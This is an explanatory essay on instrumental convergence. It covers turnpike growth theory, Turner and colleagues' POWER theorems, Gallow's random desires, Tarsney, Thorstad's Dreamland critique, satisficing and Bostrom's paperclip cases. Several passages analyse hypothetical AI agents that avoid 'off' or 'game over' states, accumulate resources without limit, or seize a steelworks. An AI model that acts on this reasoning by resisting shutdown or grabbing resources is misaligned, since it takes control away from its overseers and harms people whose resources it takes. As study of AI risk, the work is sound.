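An agent can't always move resources between uses. An H100 chip uses at most 16.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, so an agent with one chip needs a second before it can use more electricity for computing.

The bicycle builder from earlier had the same problem when it had 30 wheels but only 10 frames. Suppose a shop offers one frame for every 3 wheels. The builder can exchange 6 wheels for 2 frames, which leaves it with 12 frames and 24 wheels, enough for 12 bicycles. If it started with 40 wheels, it could exchange 12 for 4 frames and build 14 bicycles.

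| Wheels at the start | Bicycles without exchange | Bicycles with exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 12 |
| 40 | 10 | 14 |

Wheels beyond the first 20 are useless to the builder unless it can exchange them for whatever it lacks. If it can, every 5 extra wheels make another bicycle, because 3 of them can be exchanged for a frame and the other 2 fitted to it.

An agent can't always exchange other resources for time. If it has a deadline tomorrow, it can rent more computers and run more searches at once, but if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, extra computers won't finish it sooner.

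### Reinvestment

Some resources can produce more of themselves. A solar power station can power a factory that makes solar panels, for example. If an agent reinvests everything and its stock grows at a rate g per period, after n periods the stock is

(1 + g)^n

times as large as it was at the start. At 5 per cent a period, it is about 11.5 times as large after 50 periods.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units that grow by 5% per period for 50 periods, and its score is the total number of units it spends on its goal, regardless of when it spends them. If it spends everything immediately, it scores 100. If it spends the 5 units of growth each period and the original 100 at the end, it scores 350. If it reinvests all the growth and spends everything at the end, it scores about 1,147.

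The calculation is the same whether the agent spends its units on paperclips, chess or counting sand. Three agents with these goals could follow the same plan for 50 periods and differ only in how they then used what they had accumulated. This holds only if the agents don't mind waiting (which a later section covers), their stocks survive and growth continues at the same rate.

Over 50 periods, a stock of resources grows 2.7-fold at 2 per cent per period and 117-fold at 10 per cent. A constant rate can't last forever, because, as Bostrom points out, the speed of light would limit a spreading civilisation to polynomial growth, which eventually falls behind growth at any constant percentage. For example, if the civilisation's resources fill a sphere whose radius grows by the same distance each period, the sphere's volume grows by less than 5 per cent per period after about 60 periods.

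### Turnpike theory

Economists have studied a similar idea since the middle of the twentieth century, starting from John von Neumann's model of an economy that makes all its own inputs. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the model is used to find the highest rate at which the economy can keep expanding. When the economy expands this way, every stock grows at the same rate, so an economy with twice as many oxen as ploughs would keep that ratio as it grew.

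In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared this path to a turnpike, an American toll motorway. A driver on a short journey may do best on minor roads, but on a long enough journey it's worth going out of the way to join the turnpike and leaving it near the destination. Similarly, an economy with enough time should move to the mix of stocks that grows fastest, even if the goal is a different final mix.

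Suppose a paperclip maker has 100 tonnes of wire and wants as much wire as possible on a fixed date. Wire doesn't multiply, but the maker can exchange it for self-reproducing factories that grow by 5 per cent a period. It loses 20 per cent of the value when it buys the factories and another 20 per cent when it turns them back into wire.

| Periods available | Wire if the agent keeps it | Wire if the agent uses factories |
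|---|---|---|
| 5 | **100** | 82 |
| 10 | 100 | **104** |
| 50 | 100 | **734** |

The detour isn't worthwhile with 5 periods, but with 50 it multiplies the final amount of wire by more than seven. A sand counter with 100 cameras and the same exchange costs would also do best to own factories for most of the 50 periods.

Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to von Neumann's path except for a limited number of periods, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the path. If the limit is 10 periods, for example, a best path of 50 periods is close to von Neumann's path for at least 40 of them, and a best path of 1,000 periods is close to it for at least 990.

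The setting is quite restrictive:

- Only the final state matters. The agent gets no reward from anything it makes or uses along the way.
- The economy is closed, so it produces everything it needs.
- Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles every output.

The agent must also be able to reach the turnpike from its starting point and turn what it accumulates into what it wants. The second requirement is Bostrom's condition about technology, since a fast-growing stock of factories doesn't help an agent that can't convert it into anything its goal requires.

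The Earth doesn't fit the other conditions very well. Land is in fixed supply, so doubling every input may be impossible. Several agents following the same path may also compete for the same land, energy and ore, so they can't all grow as fast as one could alone.

Later theorems relax some of Radner's assumptions, but their conclusions can be less specific. McKenzie proved in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) that efficient paths approach a set of production plans that includes von Neumann's path. If the set contains several plans, two efficient agents might accumulate different mixes of goods. McKenzie's later survey covers models with discounting and models whose returns first increase and then diminish.

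Many economic models also count what people consume along the way. In the standard example in *Optimal Growth*, a planner must reach a given stock of capital by a given date. The later the date, the more closely the best path resembles the best path with no end date. Planners with the same preferences about consumption but different final targets can therefore share most of their path. This doesn't mean planners who want different goods along the way will share it.

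The agents' attitudes to risk matter too. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) concerns investors who care only about their wealth at a distant date. If the market grows enough, the best final payoffs for a broad class of investors approach those for a standard investor, who would risk the same fraction of a large fortune as of a small one. But that fraction can differ between standard investors, so two agents could both plan to accumulate for a century and still want different investments.

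## How large a share of goals favours having more options

A free resource that an agent can leave unused never lowers the agent's best possible score, whatever its goal, so this case doesn't require counting goals.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for extra power that lets an agent improve on its old prospects in every direction. Every agent then gains, unless it values all outcomes equally. For example, suppose the world can end up in one of three states, and an agent can spend its budget on making its favourite more likely. A small budget gives the favourite a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 25 per cent. A large budget gives the favourite 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. If M is the agent's reward for its favourite state and m is the average of its three rewards, it can expect

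0.25M + 0.75m with the small budget, and

0.7M + 0.3m with the large one.

The second figure is higher whenever M is greater than m, which is always the case unless all three rewards are equal. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work like this, but adds that assuming they help with every possible end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Counting becomes necessary when an agent must give up some outcomes to gain others, and Tarsney thinks most real choices are like this. Imagine a fork where one road leads to k possible end states and the other leads to a single one. Each end state has an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. All k + 1 end states are then equally likely to be the best, so the first road contains the best one with probability

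k/(k + 1).

This is a half if k is 1, two thirds if k is 2 and 99 per cent if k is 99.

The share of goals that favour the first road is smaller if taking it also reduces the agent's reward. The table shows how often the first road is still the better choice when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| End states on the first road | No cost | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 21% |
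| 9 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% | 49% |

If taking the first road subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the share of agents that favour it can't rise above 80 per cent, however many end states it has. No end state on that road is then worth more than 0.8, and the single end state on the other road is worth more than 0.8 to a fifth of the agents.

### What "nearly any" can mean

When an agent can gain resources without giving anything up, and those resources are useful for every purpose, "nearly any reward function" can mean every function that isn't trivial and whose highest score the agent hasn't already reached. When the agent has to give something up, the phrase refers to a share of goals, and we need to know how to measure that share.

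Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. We therefore can't find the share by counting goals, and have to decide how much weight each goal gets. We get the formula k/(k + 1) if we set the weights by giving every end state a random reward. In a group of agents that all wanted the single end state on the second road, the share in favour of the first road would be zero.

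### An average over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures how useful a position is across many goals. Its model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state gives a reward, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy gets the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

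Let V(s) be the total that an optimal policy gets from state s with the reward function R. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions from some chosen distribution. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the figure would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

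Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives the same reward at every step, so the POWER of the dead end is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the state with the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of the starting state is 2/3.

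In a third case, the agent can stay in the first state but must return to it immediately after each visit to the second. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. The agent benefits less from a good second state because it can be there only every other step.

These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution gives the dead end a reward of 1 and every other state 0, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. To say that one state "usually" has more POWER than another, Turner and colleagues therefore compare distributions by rearranging rewards.

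### "Most" as a vote

Rearranging a reward function means assigning the same list of rewards to the states in a different order. Suppose an agent can go left to end state A, or go right and then choose between B and C. If the three rewards are 5, 2 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 5, and going right is best in the other four. The table gives the counts for this list of rewards and three others.

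| Rewards | Different arrangements | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements. They call a statement true for "most" reward functions if it never loses the vote, whatever the list of rewards. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tied vote is enough and a win doesn't require a majority of the arrangements. With the rewards 5, 5 and 0, right wins even though two of the three arrangements give the agent no reason to prefer it.

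At least as many arrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left. When left is better, A's reward is higher than B's and C's. Swapping the rewards of A and B then gives B the highest reward, which makes right better. The swap always turns different arrangements into different arrangements, so each one that favours left has its own counterpart that favours right.

### Keeping options open

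Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to longer journeys. We can picture their main example as a corridor between two rooms, each with two spots. Once the agent enters a room, it can't go back. It can stay as long as it likes at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one spot in the left-hand room. Whenever it visits the other left-hand spot, it must step back at once.

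The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. Swapping each spot on the left with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The agent can also stay at the second spot on the right, which has no equivalent on the left. According to the proposition, going right therefore leads to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate.

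The proposition requires that the agent can't reach the states in either room any other way, and that it can't return to its starting point after going left. The copy must also be exact, including the timing. Suppose A is one step away on the left, while B and C are two steps away on the right, beyond a state that gives no reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed, going right is better for 2γ/3 of reward functions. That is 60 per cent if γ is 0.9 but only 33 per cent if γ is 0.5, because an impatient agent would rather have a fairly good reward soon than a better one later.

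Turner and colleagues accept that real environments rarely have such exact symmetries. Their later results avoid the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. The time such an agent takes to reach a good state doesn't affect that average.

### Pac-Man

If an agent can reach at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere else (Corollary 6.14). This is the same situation as the fork with k end states.

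The corollary applies to pleasant states as well as dangerous ones. If a robot can stop anywhere in a room, under most reward functions it does best to settle permanently somewhere other than the exact centre, although it may often pass through the centre. A terminal state is different because an agent can never leave it, so an agent that does best by ending up elsewhere must avoid entering it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of the game but replace the usual score with other reward functions. In their example, going left kills the player at once and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward over time therefore does best by not going left.

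The "game over" state in this model shows the final arrangement of the board, so dying later in another part of the maze counts as a different outcome. The example shows that most reward functions favour not dying immediately, though some of them may give their highest reward to a different "game over" state.

It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER, because the choice with more POWER can be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to three lasting options and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. With uniform rewards, the first road has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But the first road is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those where the third option is the best. For the rest, the second road reaches the best option sooner.

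### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that an optimal agent will usually gather resources at other agents' expense if it values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. They present this as an extrapolation from their theorems, none of which is about resources.

A shopping example shows why the conjecture is plausible and how much it depends on the details. An agent must choose between two towns, each selling five different goods for one coin apiece. It can buy at most one of each good, and any unspent coins disappear at the end of the day. With one coin, the agent can choose from 6 bundles, counting the empty one, and with two coins it can choose from 16.

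Suppose the agent would receive one coin in the first town and two in the second, and each bundle in each town has an independent random reward. The second town has 16 of the 22 bundles, so it has the best one with probability 16/22, or about 73 per cent. If the towns offered four and five coins instead, the probability would fall to about 51 per cent, because the fifth coin would add only one bundle to the 31 that the agent could buy with four.

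To turn the conjecture into a theorem about real agents, somebody would have to deal with several assumptions in the existing results:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- Rewards depend on states, so the agent doesn't care how it reached them.
- One set of options contains an exact copy of another. Irregular random events can spoil the match.
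- Every rearrangement of the rewards gets one vote, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

The assumption of an optimal policy matters because a real agent may not know what it can do. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery.

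Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent has an astronomical number of possible actions. In one region, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second region, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second region has more end states, but an agent that has only tried actions at random will almost certainly have found only the fifth, so the first region is more useful to it.

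They also calculate how the agent's POWER grows as it learns. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, their formulas give the following figures.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 |
| How to reach three of the five end states | 3/4 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 |

The environment is the same in every row, so the agent gains only by learning how to use it, as an agent with a larger search budget might.

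In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the counting argument to agents that needn't be optimal. He developed the extension with the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli. It covers "retargetable" decision-making procedures, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

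For example, suppose a careless agent picks an end state at random, with probability proportional to its reward. If A has a reward of 5, B has 2 and C has 0, the agent goes left to A 71 per cent of the time. If we swap the rewards of A and B, it goes right 71 per cent of the time. So we can match votes for left with votes for right just as before, even though this agent often makes the wrong choice. The argument doesn't work for a toy car that always turns left, because changing the rewards doesn't affect what it does.

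The dissertation also gives a lower bound on how strong the tendency is. The more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of settings that lead the agent to seek it. In the fork example, if the right-hand road has k end states, we can swap A's reward with that of any of them, so each arrangement that favours A corresponds to k arrangements that favour the right-hand road.

Turner argues that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable. This is reasonable, since developers want methods they can apply to many tasks. But the theorem counts settings of the training process, and does not directly show which goals a trained system will have. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, but they label this step speculation. Thorstad objects that this step goes far beyond their formal results and needs its own argument.

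### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random. A desire function gives each possible world a number. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected number, that higher and lower numbers are equally likely, and that the numbers for different worlds are independent. He then asks whether Sia is more likely than chance to make certain choices.

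If Sia must choose between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected value of an act that might lead to any of four worlds is an average of four random numbers, so it is seldom very high or very low. An act that will certainly lead to one world is therefore more likely to be either the best option or the worst.

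The effect is small. In Gallow's illustration, which assumes normally distributed desires, Sia chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. We get the same figures if the acts have one, two and four equally likely results, respectively. Gallow also proves that if Sia's desires can depend on which act she performs, and three acts are available, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

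Gallow finds a potentially much larger effect when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent called Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she takes the first only 10 per cent of the time. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which arises for a similar reason.

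But he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent or surviving. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though playing may kill her.

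Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. Similarly, an agent biased towards some act may still have only a small chance of performing it.

### Whole plans and first steps

Two complete plans can be equally attractive to a random agent even if nearly all the best plans start with the same step. To find out whether agents converge on a step, we have to look at all the plans that contain it.

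For example, an agent might have a broken ornament-making machine. First it either repairs the machine or leaves it alone. Then, on each of two turns, it presses a red or a blue button. The four possible sequences of presses make four different ornaments if the machine has been repaired, and nothing if it hasn't.

Four of the eight complete plans start with repairing the machine, and each leads to a different result. The other four all make nothing, so there are five possible results. A random desire is equally likely to favour a given plan that makes an ornament or one that makes nothing. But if each result has an independent random reward, the agent does best to repair the machine first 80 per cent of the time. This isn't a bias towards having more choices, because the agent has the same number of later choices either way, but they affect the result only if it repairs the machine.

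Gallow would get a different figure because he models the agent's desires as being about complete worlds, including everything the agent does. There are eight possible histories, and if each had an independent value, the best one would include a repair only half the time. He defends this approach by arguing that a real agent may care about what it does along the way. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to collect resources.

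That is a fair point about goals that concern the agent's own conduct, but the assumption of independence is harder to defend. Pressing red twice on a dead machine is almost the same as pressing blue twice, and few agents would care about the difference. If an agent's desires depend mostly on the ornaments and only slightly on the buttons, the share that favours a repair is close to 80 per cent. Gallow's results show no convergence in general when every difference between histories matters equally, but they are compatible with strong convergence on particular tools and resources when agents care mainly about outcomes.

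### When options cannot be ranked

Tarsney also draws goals at random, but he assumes less about the distribution. He assumes that every outcome has the same prospects, that no kind of goal is ruled out in advance, and that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in some comparisons. If one option allows everything another does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose it. But some options can't be ranked by power unless we know more about the agent's goals. The table shows an example with four outcomes, based on the one in his proof. Each agent gives a reward of 1 to the outcomes it likes and 0 to the others.

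| What the agent can do | Expected reward if it likes three outcomes | Expected reward if it likes one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely | 1 | 0.33 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Bring about any outcome with a probability of 97 per cent | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bring about any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes mainly needs to avoid the bad one, so it prefers the first option to the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Rearranging the rewards doesn't change either preference. From this, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose.

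A fire extinguisher helps an agent avoid one disaster, while a laboratory may help it achieve one rare success. We can't say which resource helps with a larger share of goals until we know how many outcomes a typical agent would be happy with.

The last two rows of the table illustrate why Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents that could become extremely powerful. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better, whatever its goals. Near-certainty is almost as good, though the easily pleased agent would still slightly prefer to rule out the one outcome it dislikes.

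Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many competing agents, where nobody can come close to absolute power and trying to gain power is risky, he thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the results of Turner and colleagues depend too much on how we divide the world into states. Suppose designers replace an agent's single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' reasoning then implies that most reward functions favour entering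 it.

Adding states to an option can greatly increase the share of goals that favour it. Suppose an agent can stay in an "off" state or in one of four other states, and the rewards are random and independent. Switching off is then best 20 per cent of the time. If we replace the "off" state with a dreamland of 96 states for counting sheep, entering the dreamland is best 96 per cent of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and we can't infer much about whether agents will avoid "off" from the fact that it is a single state. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless.

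The first reply seems right, and it also applies to the broken machine. We should count two outcomes separately only to the extent that agents are likely to value them differently. Resources probably do better by this standard than Dreamland does. Steel can become a bridge, a ship or a surgical instrument, and agents with many different goals would value these very differently. But this requires a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was meant to work without such a judgement.

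Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about behaviour by counting the rearranged reward functions that favour an option. An agent acts on the reward function it has, so the count is informative only if its designers or its training could easily have given it one of the others. He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the values of these four acts, helping would be best in only a quarter of the arrangements, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to do anything but help.

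He also objects that Turner and colleagues move too quickly from keeping options open to taking resources. An agent might keep plenty of options open with modest resources, and taking resources from people could close off options that depend on their cooperation. The theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down, if its reward function favours that.

These objections weaken the case for expecting AI to take power from humanity, which is Thorstad's main concern. They weaken the claim that free resources would help much less, since even the old lady's helper in his example could do more good with a car.

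### Goals that people choose

None of these writers claims that real AI systems get their goals at random. Gallow assumes this for the sake of argument, but suggests that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. Tarsney allows that future agents may predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

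If goals are not drawn at random, the share that favours resources could be smaller or larger. Designers can set a limited task, such as Gallow's example of fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to collect resources would only delay an agent with this goal, though it would still benefit if somebody gave it a faster vehicle. Designers can also ask for as much profit, or as many proofs, as possible. A random draw would seldom produce goals like these, because it makes a world with a thousand proofs no more likely to be valuable than a world with one.

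Training could also produce goals that nobody chose. Turner describes a scenario in which agents learn to value resources because getting them improved their performance during training. If this happened, trained agents would favour resources more often than agents with random goals would. He presents the scenario only as an illustration and says its details are implausibly specific.

A mathematical argument can't establish how common each kind of goal will be. Gallow calls for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at all.

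## When more resources do not help

An agent gains from extra resources only if its goal leaves room for a higher score and its situation lets it turn the resources into one without giving up more than it gets. If either condition fails, the resources may not help at all, or they may help but not be worth acquiring. The table separates these cases by whether the agent would benefit if it were simply given the resources.

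| Exception | Would a free gift help? | Is it worth acquiring more? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is constant | No | No |
| The agent has reached its highest score | No | No |
| The deadline is short, or later rewards count for little | Yes | Often not |
| The goal penalises holding or using resources | No, and it may do harm | No |
| Acquisition costs more than it returns | Yes | No |
| The agent lacks the technology to use the resource | Only if it can trade | Only if it can trade |
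| Other agents react to what it has | It may help or harm | It depends on the reaction |

### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent whose reward is always 7 gains nothing from more resources. Neither does an agent with a satiable objective once it has met that objective. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it makes 32 paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. It needs about 32 grams of wire and seems to have no use for another tonne.

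Bostrom replies in a footnote that even this agent could keep acquiring resources without limit. An agent that maximises expected reward can't be certain that it has succeeded, so it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32 paperclips of the right kind. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected reward.

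How long the agent keeps checking depends on the resources each check uses. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk.

| Check | Risk of error afterwards | Gain from the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 0.001% | 0.00009 |
| Fourth | 0.0001% | 0.000009 |

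If each check uses up a thousandth of the goal's value, only the first is worth making. If each uses up a millionth, the agent should make four checks, and if each uses up a billionth, seven. Each thousandfold reduction adds only three checks, so the agent will acquire resources without limit only if acquiring them uses up almost none of the goal's value.

Bostrom includes this condition himself when he says the agent could behave like this if there were "no relevant cost". For an agent whose only goal is to have 32 paperclips, wasted electricity is not a relevant cost. A check has a relevant cost only if it lowers the chance of ending up with the paperclips, perhaps by damaging one or provoking somebody to confiscate them. That reduction could be far below 0.001. Designers could raise the cost by deducting a small amount from the reward for every check, but they would then have to specify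 what counts as a check.

The agent may have more use for resources if it must keep the paperclips as well as make them. Suppose it scores 1 only if the paperclips survive for a century, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody steals them. Their chance of surviving is then 37 per cent. A guard that cuts the yearly risk tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, raises this to 90 per cent. A second guard who cuts the risk tenfold again raises it to 99 per cent, and a third to 99.9 per cent. If each guard lowers the score by 0.001, the first three are worth having, but a fourth isn't because it would raise the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points.

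### An agent that cares about one small place

Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers for planning and stronger defences around the planet. Its goal is limited in space but may still be open-ended, because the agent can keep making the planet a little better or safer.

Bostrom's argument relies on the agent losing less and less to acquire each new batch of resources. Suppose the agent gains 8 points from the first batch and loses 2 acquiring it, and each later batch gains it half as much as the one before. If the loss also halves each time, the gain is always four times the loss, and the agent should never stop. If the loss falls by only a quarter each time, the agent would gain 0.5 points from the fifth batch and lose about 0.63, so it should stop after four.

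Self-reproducing probes would make the first of these patterns plausible. Without such technology, an agent with a local goal may soon reach the point where expansion uses more resources than it adds.

### Deadlines

The chess robot's choice about earning money for a computer depended on how long it had left to play. More generally, suppose an agent makes a units an hour, and it could take d hours off to fetch equipment that would raise its output to b units an hour. If it has T hours left, fetching the equipment is worthwhile when b(T − d) is greater than aT, or in other words when

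T > bd/(b − a).

For example, a machine that makes 100 paperclips an hour might need two hours to fetch a second machine just like it. The trip is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than four hours away.

### Discounting

An agent that values later rewards less than immediate ones may also do better to spend its resources than to invest them. Suppose its stock grows by a fraction g each period, its score is proportional to what it spends, and it multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each period of delay. One unit spent now is worth 1. The same unit is worth γ(1 + g) if the agent lets it grow for one period and then spends it. Waiting therefore pays if

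γ(1 + g) > 1.

With growth of 5 per cent, γ must be above about 0.952. The table shows the present value of one unit after different waits.

| γ | Spend now | Wait 1 period | Wait 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.04 | **6.94** |
| 0.97 | 1 | 1.02 | **2.50** |
| 0.95 | **1** | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | **1** | 0.945 | 0.06 |

A risk of losing the stock has the same effect as heavier discounting. If γ is 0.97 and the agent has a 3 per cent chance of losing everything each period, a unit it keeps for one period is worth 0.97 × 0.97 × 1.05, or about 0.99, so it should spend now.

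Bostrom considers a harder case, in which an agent discounts exponentially but a spreading civilisation can grow only polynomially. He argues that the agent may continue to find expansion worthwhile. Although it values very distant rewards at almost nothing, it also discounts the resources that future probes will use.

Suppose a probe returns ten times the resources it uses, after a journey of 50 periods. If γ is 0.97, the return is worth about 2.2 times those resources at launch. The ratio is the same for a probe launched a thousand periods from now, because discounting reduces the value of the return and of the resources used equally. If γ is 0.95, the return is worth about 0.77 times the resources used, and the agent should never launch a probe. So discounting alone gives the agent no reason to stop expanding once it has started, but it may be a reason not to start. In another footnote,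 Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology.

### Goals that count resources as a cost

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Extra energy does not help the first agent, which can leave it unused. If the goal is instead to *hold* as few resources as possible, extra energy lowers the agent's score unless the agent can get rid of it.

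Whether more resources help can depend on the exact wording of the goal. An agent that wants to minimise its own electricity use could switch itself off, but one that wants to minimise the world's electricity use might want trucks, tools and a large staff to cut off everyone else's power.

A milder version subtracts a penalty for resource use from some other reward. If an agent scores one point per paperclip and loses 500 points per kilogram of wire, it should still use wire that makes 1,000 paperclips per kilogram. It should stop only when another kilogram would make fewer than 500 paperclips.

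### A rule of "good enough"

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described agents that "satisfice", or look for an option that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain that an artificial agent might do this by carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing targets a range of acceptable outcomes, so it isn't just a way of approximating the best outcome with fewer resources.

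Suppose a satisficer will accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing 32 paperclips. It could use wire from a cupboard, which gives a 99 per cent chance, buy a factory, which gives 99.9 per cent, or seize a steelworks, which gives 99.99 per cent. An agent that cared only about maximising its chance of success would seize the steelworks. The satisficer doesn't have to, but its rule allows it to, because all three plans meet the 95 per cent threshold.

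Which plan the satisficer carries out then depends on how it chooses among the plans that meet the threshold. If it considers the easiest plans first, it will use the cupboard. If it picks at random from many acceptable plans, and most of them involve acquiring a lot of resources, it will probably pick one that does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more worrying example, in which the agent passes its threshold by building another powerful agent to pursue the goal.

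A threshold can also be too high. The 2026 paper studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. It values each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it chose that action by the amount the action's reward exceeds or falls short of the satisfaction level. If an action's reward exceeds the level, choosing it often raises its value, so the learner settles on it. If the level is so high that every action falls short, the action chosen most often has the most negative value, so the learner keeps switching and never settles. Such an agent can benefit from more resources as long as it falls short of its threshold.

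*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected total within an interval, which sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. A satisficer is the special case where the top of the interval is the highest total the agent could achieve. If the interval is 32 to 40 paperclips, a plan that would produce a million is unacceptable. This limits the expected number of paperclips but doesn't by itself limit the resources the agent acquires, since it could acquire a steelworks and leave most of it idle.

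### When acquisition costs more than it returns

Even an agent with an open-ended goal may do best to leave some resources alone. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) uses economic theory to study a superintelligent paperclip maker. With its present technology, it can use only certain metals and equipment. If it invests θ units of resources in better technology, it can extract r(θ) units in total, which leaves r(θ) − θ units for paperclips.

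Gans assumes that the returns on technology diminish. For example, suppose r(θ) = 20√θ.

| Invested in technology | Extracted | Left for paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | **100** |
| 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |

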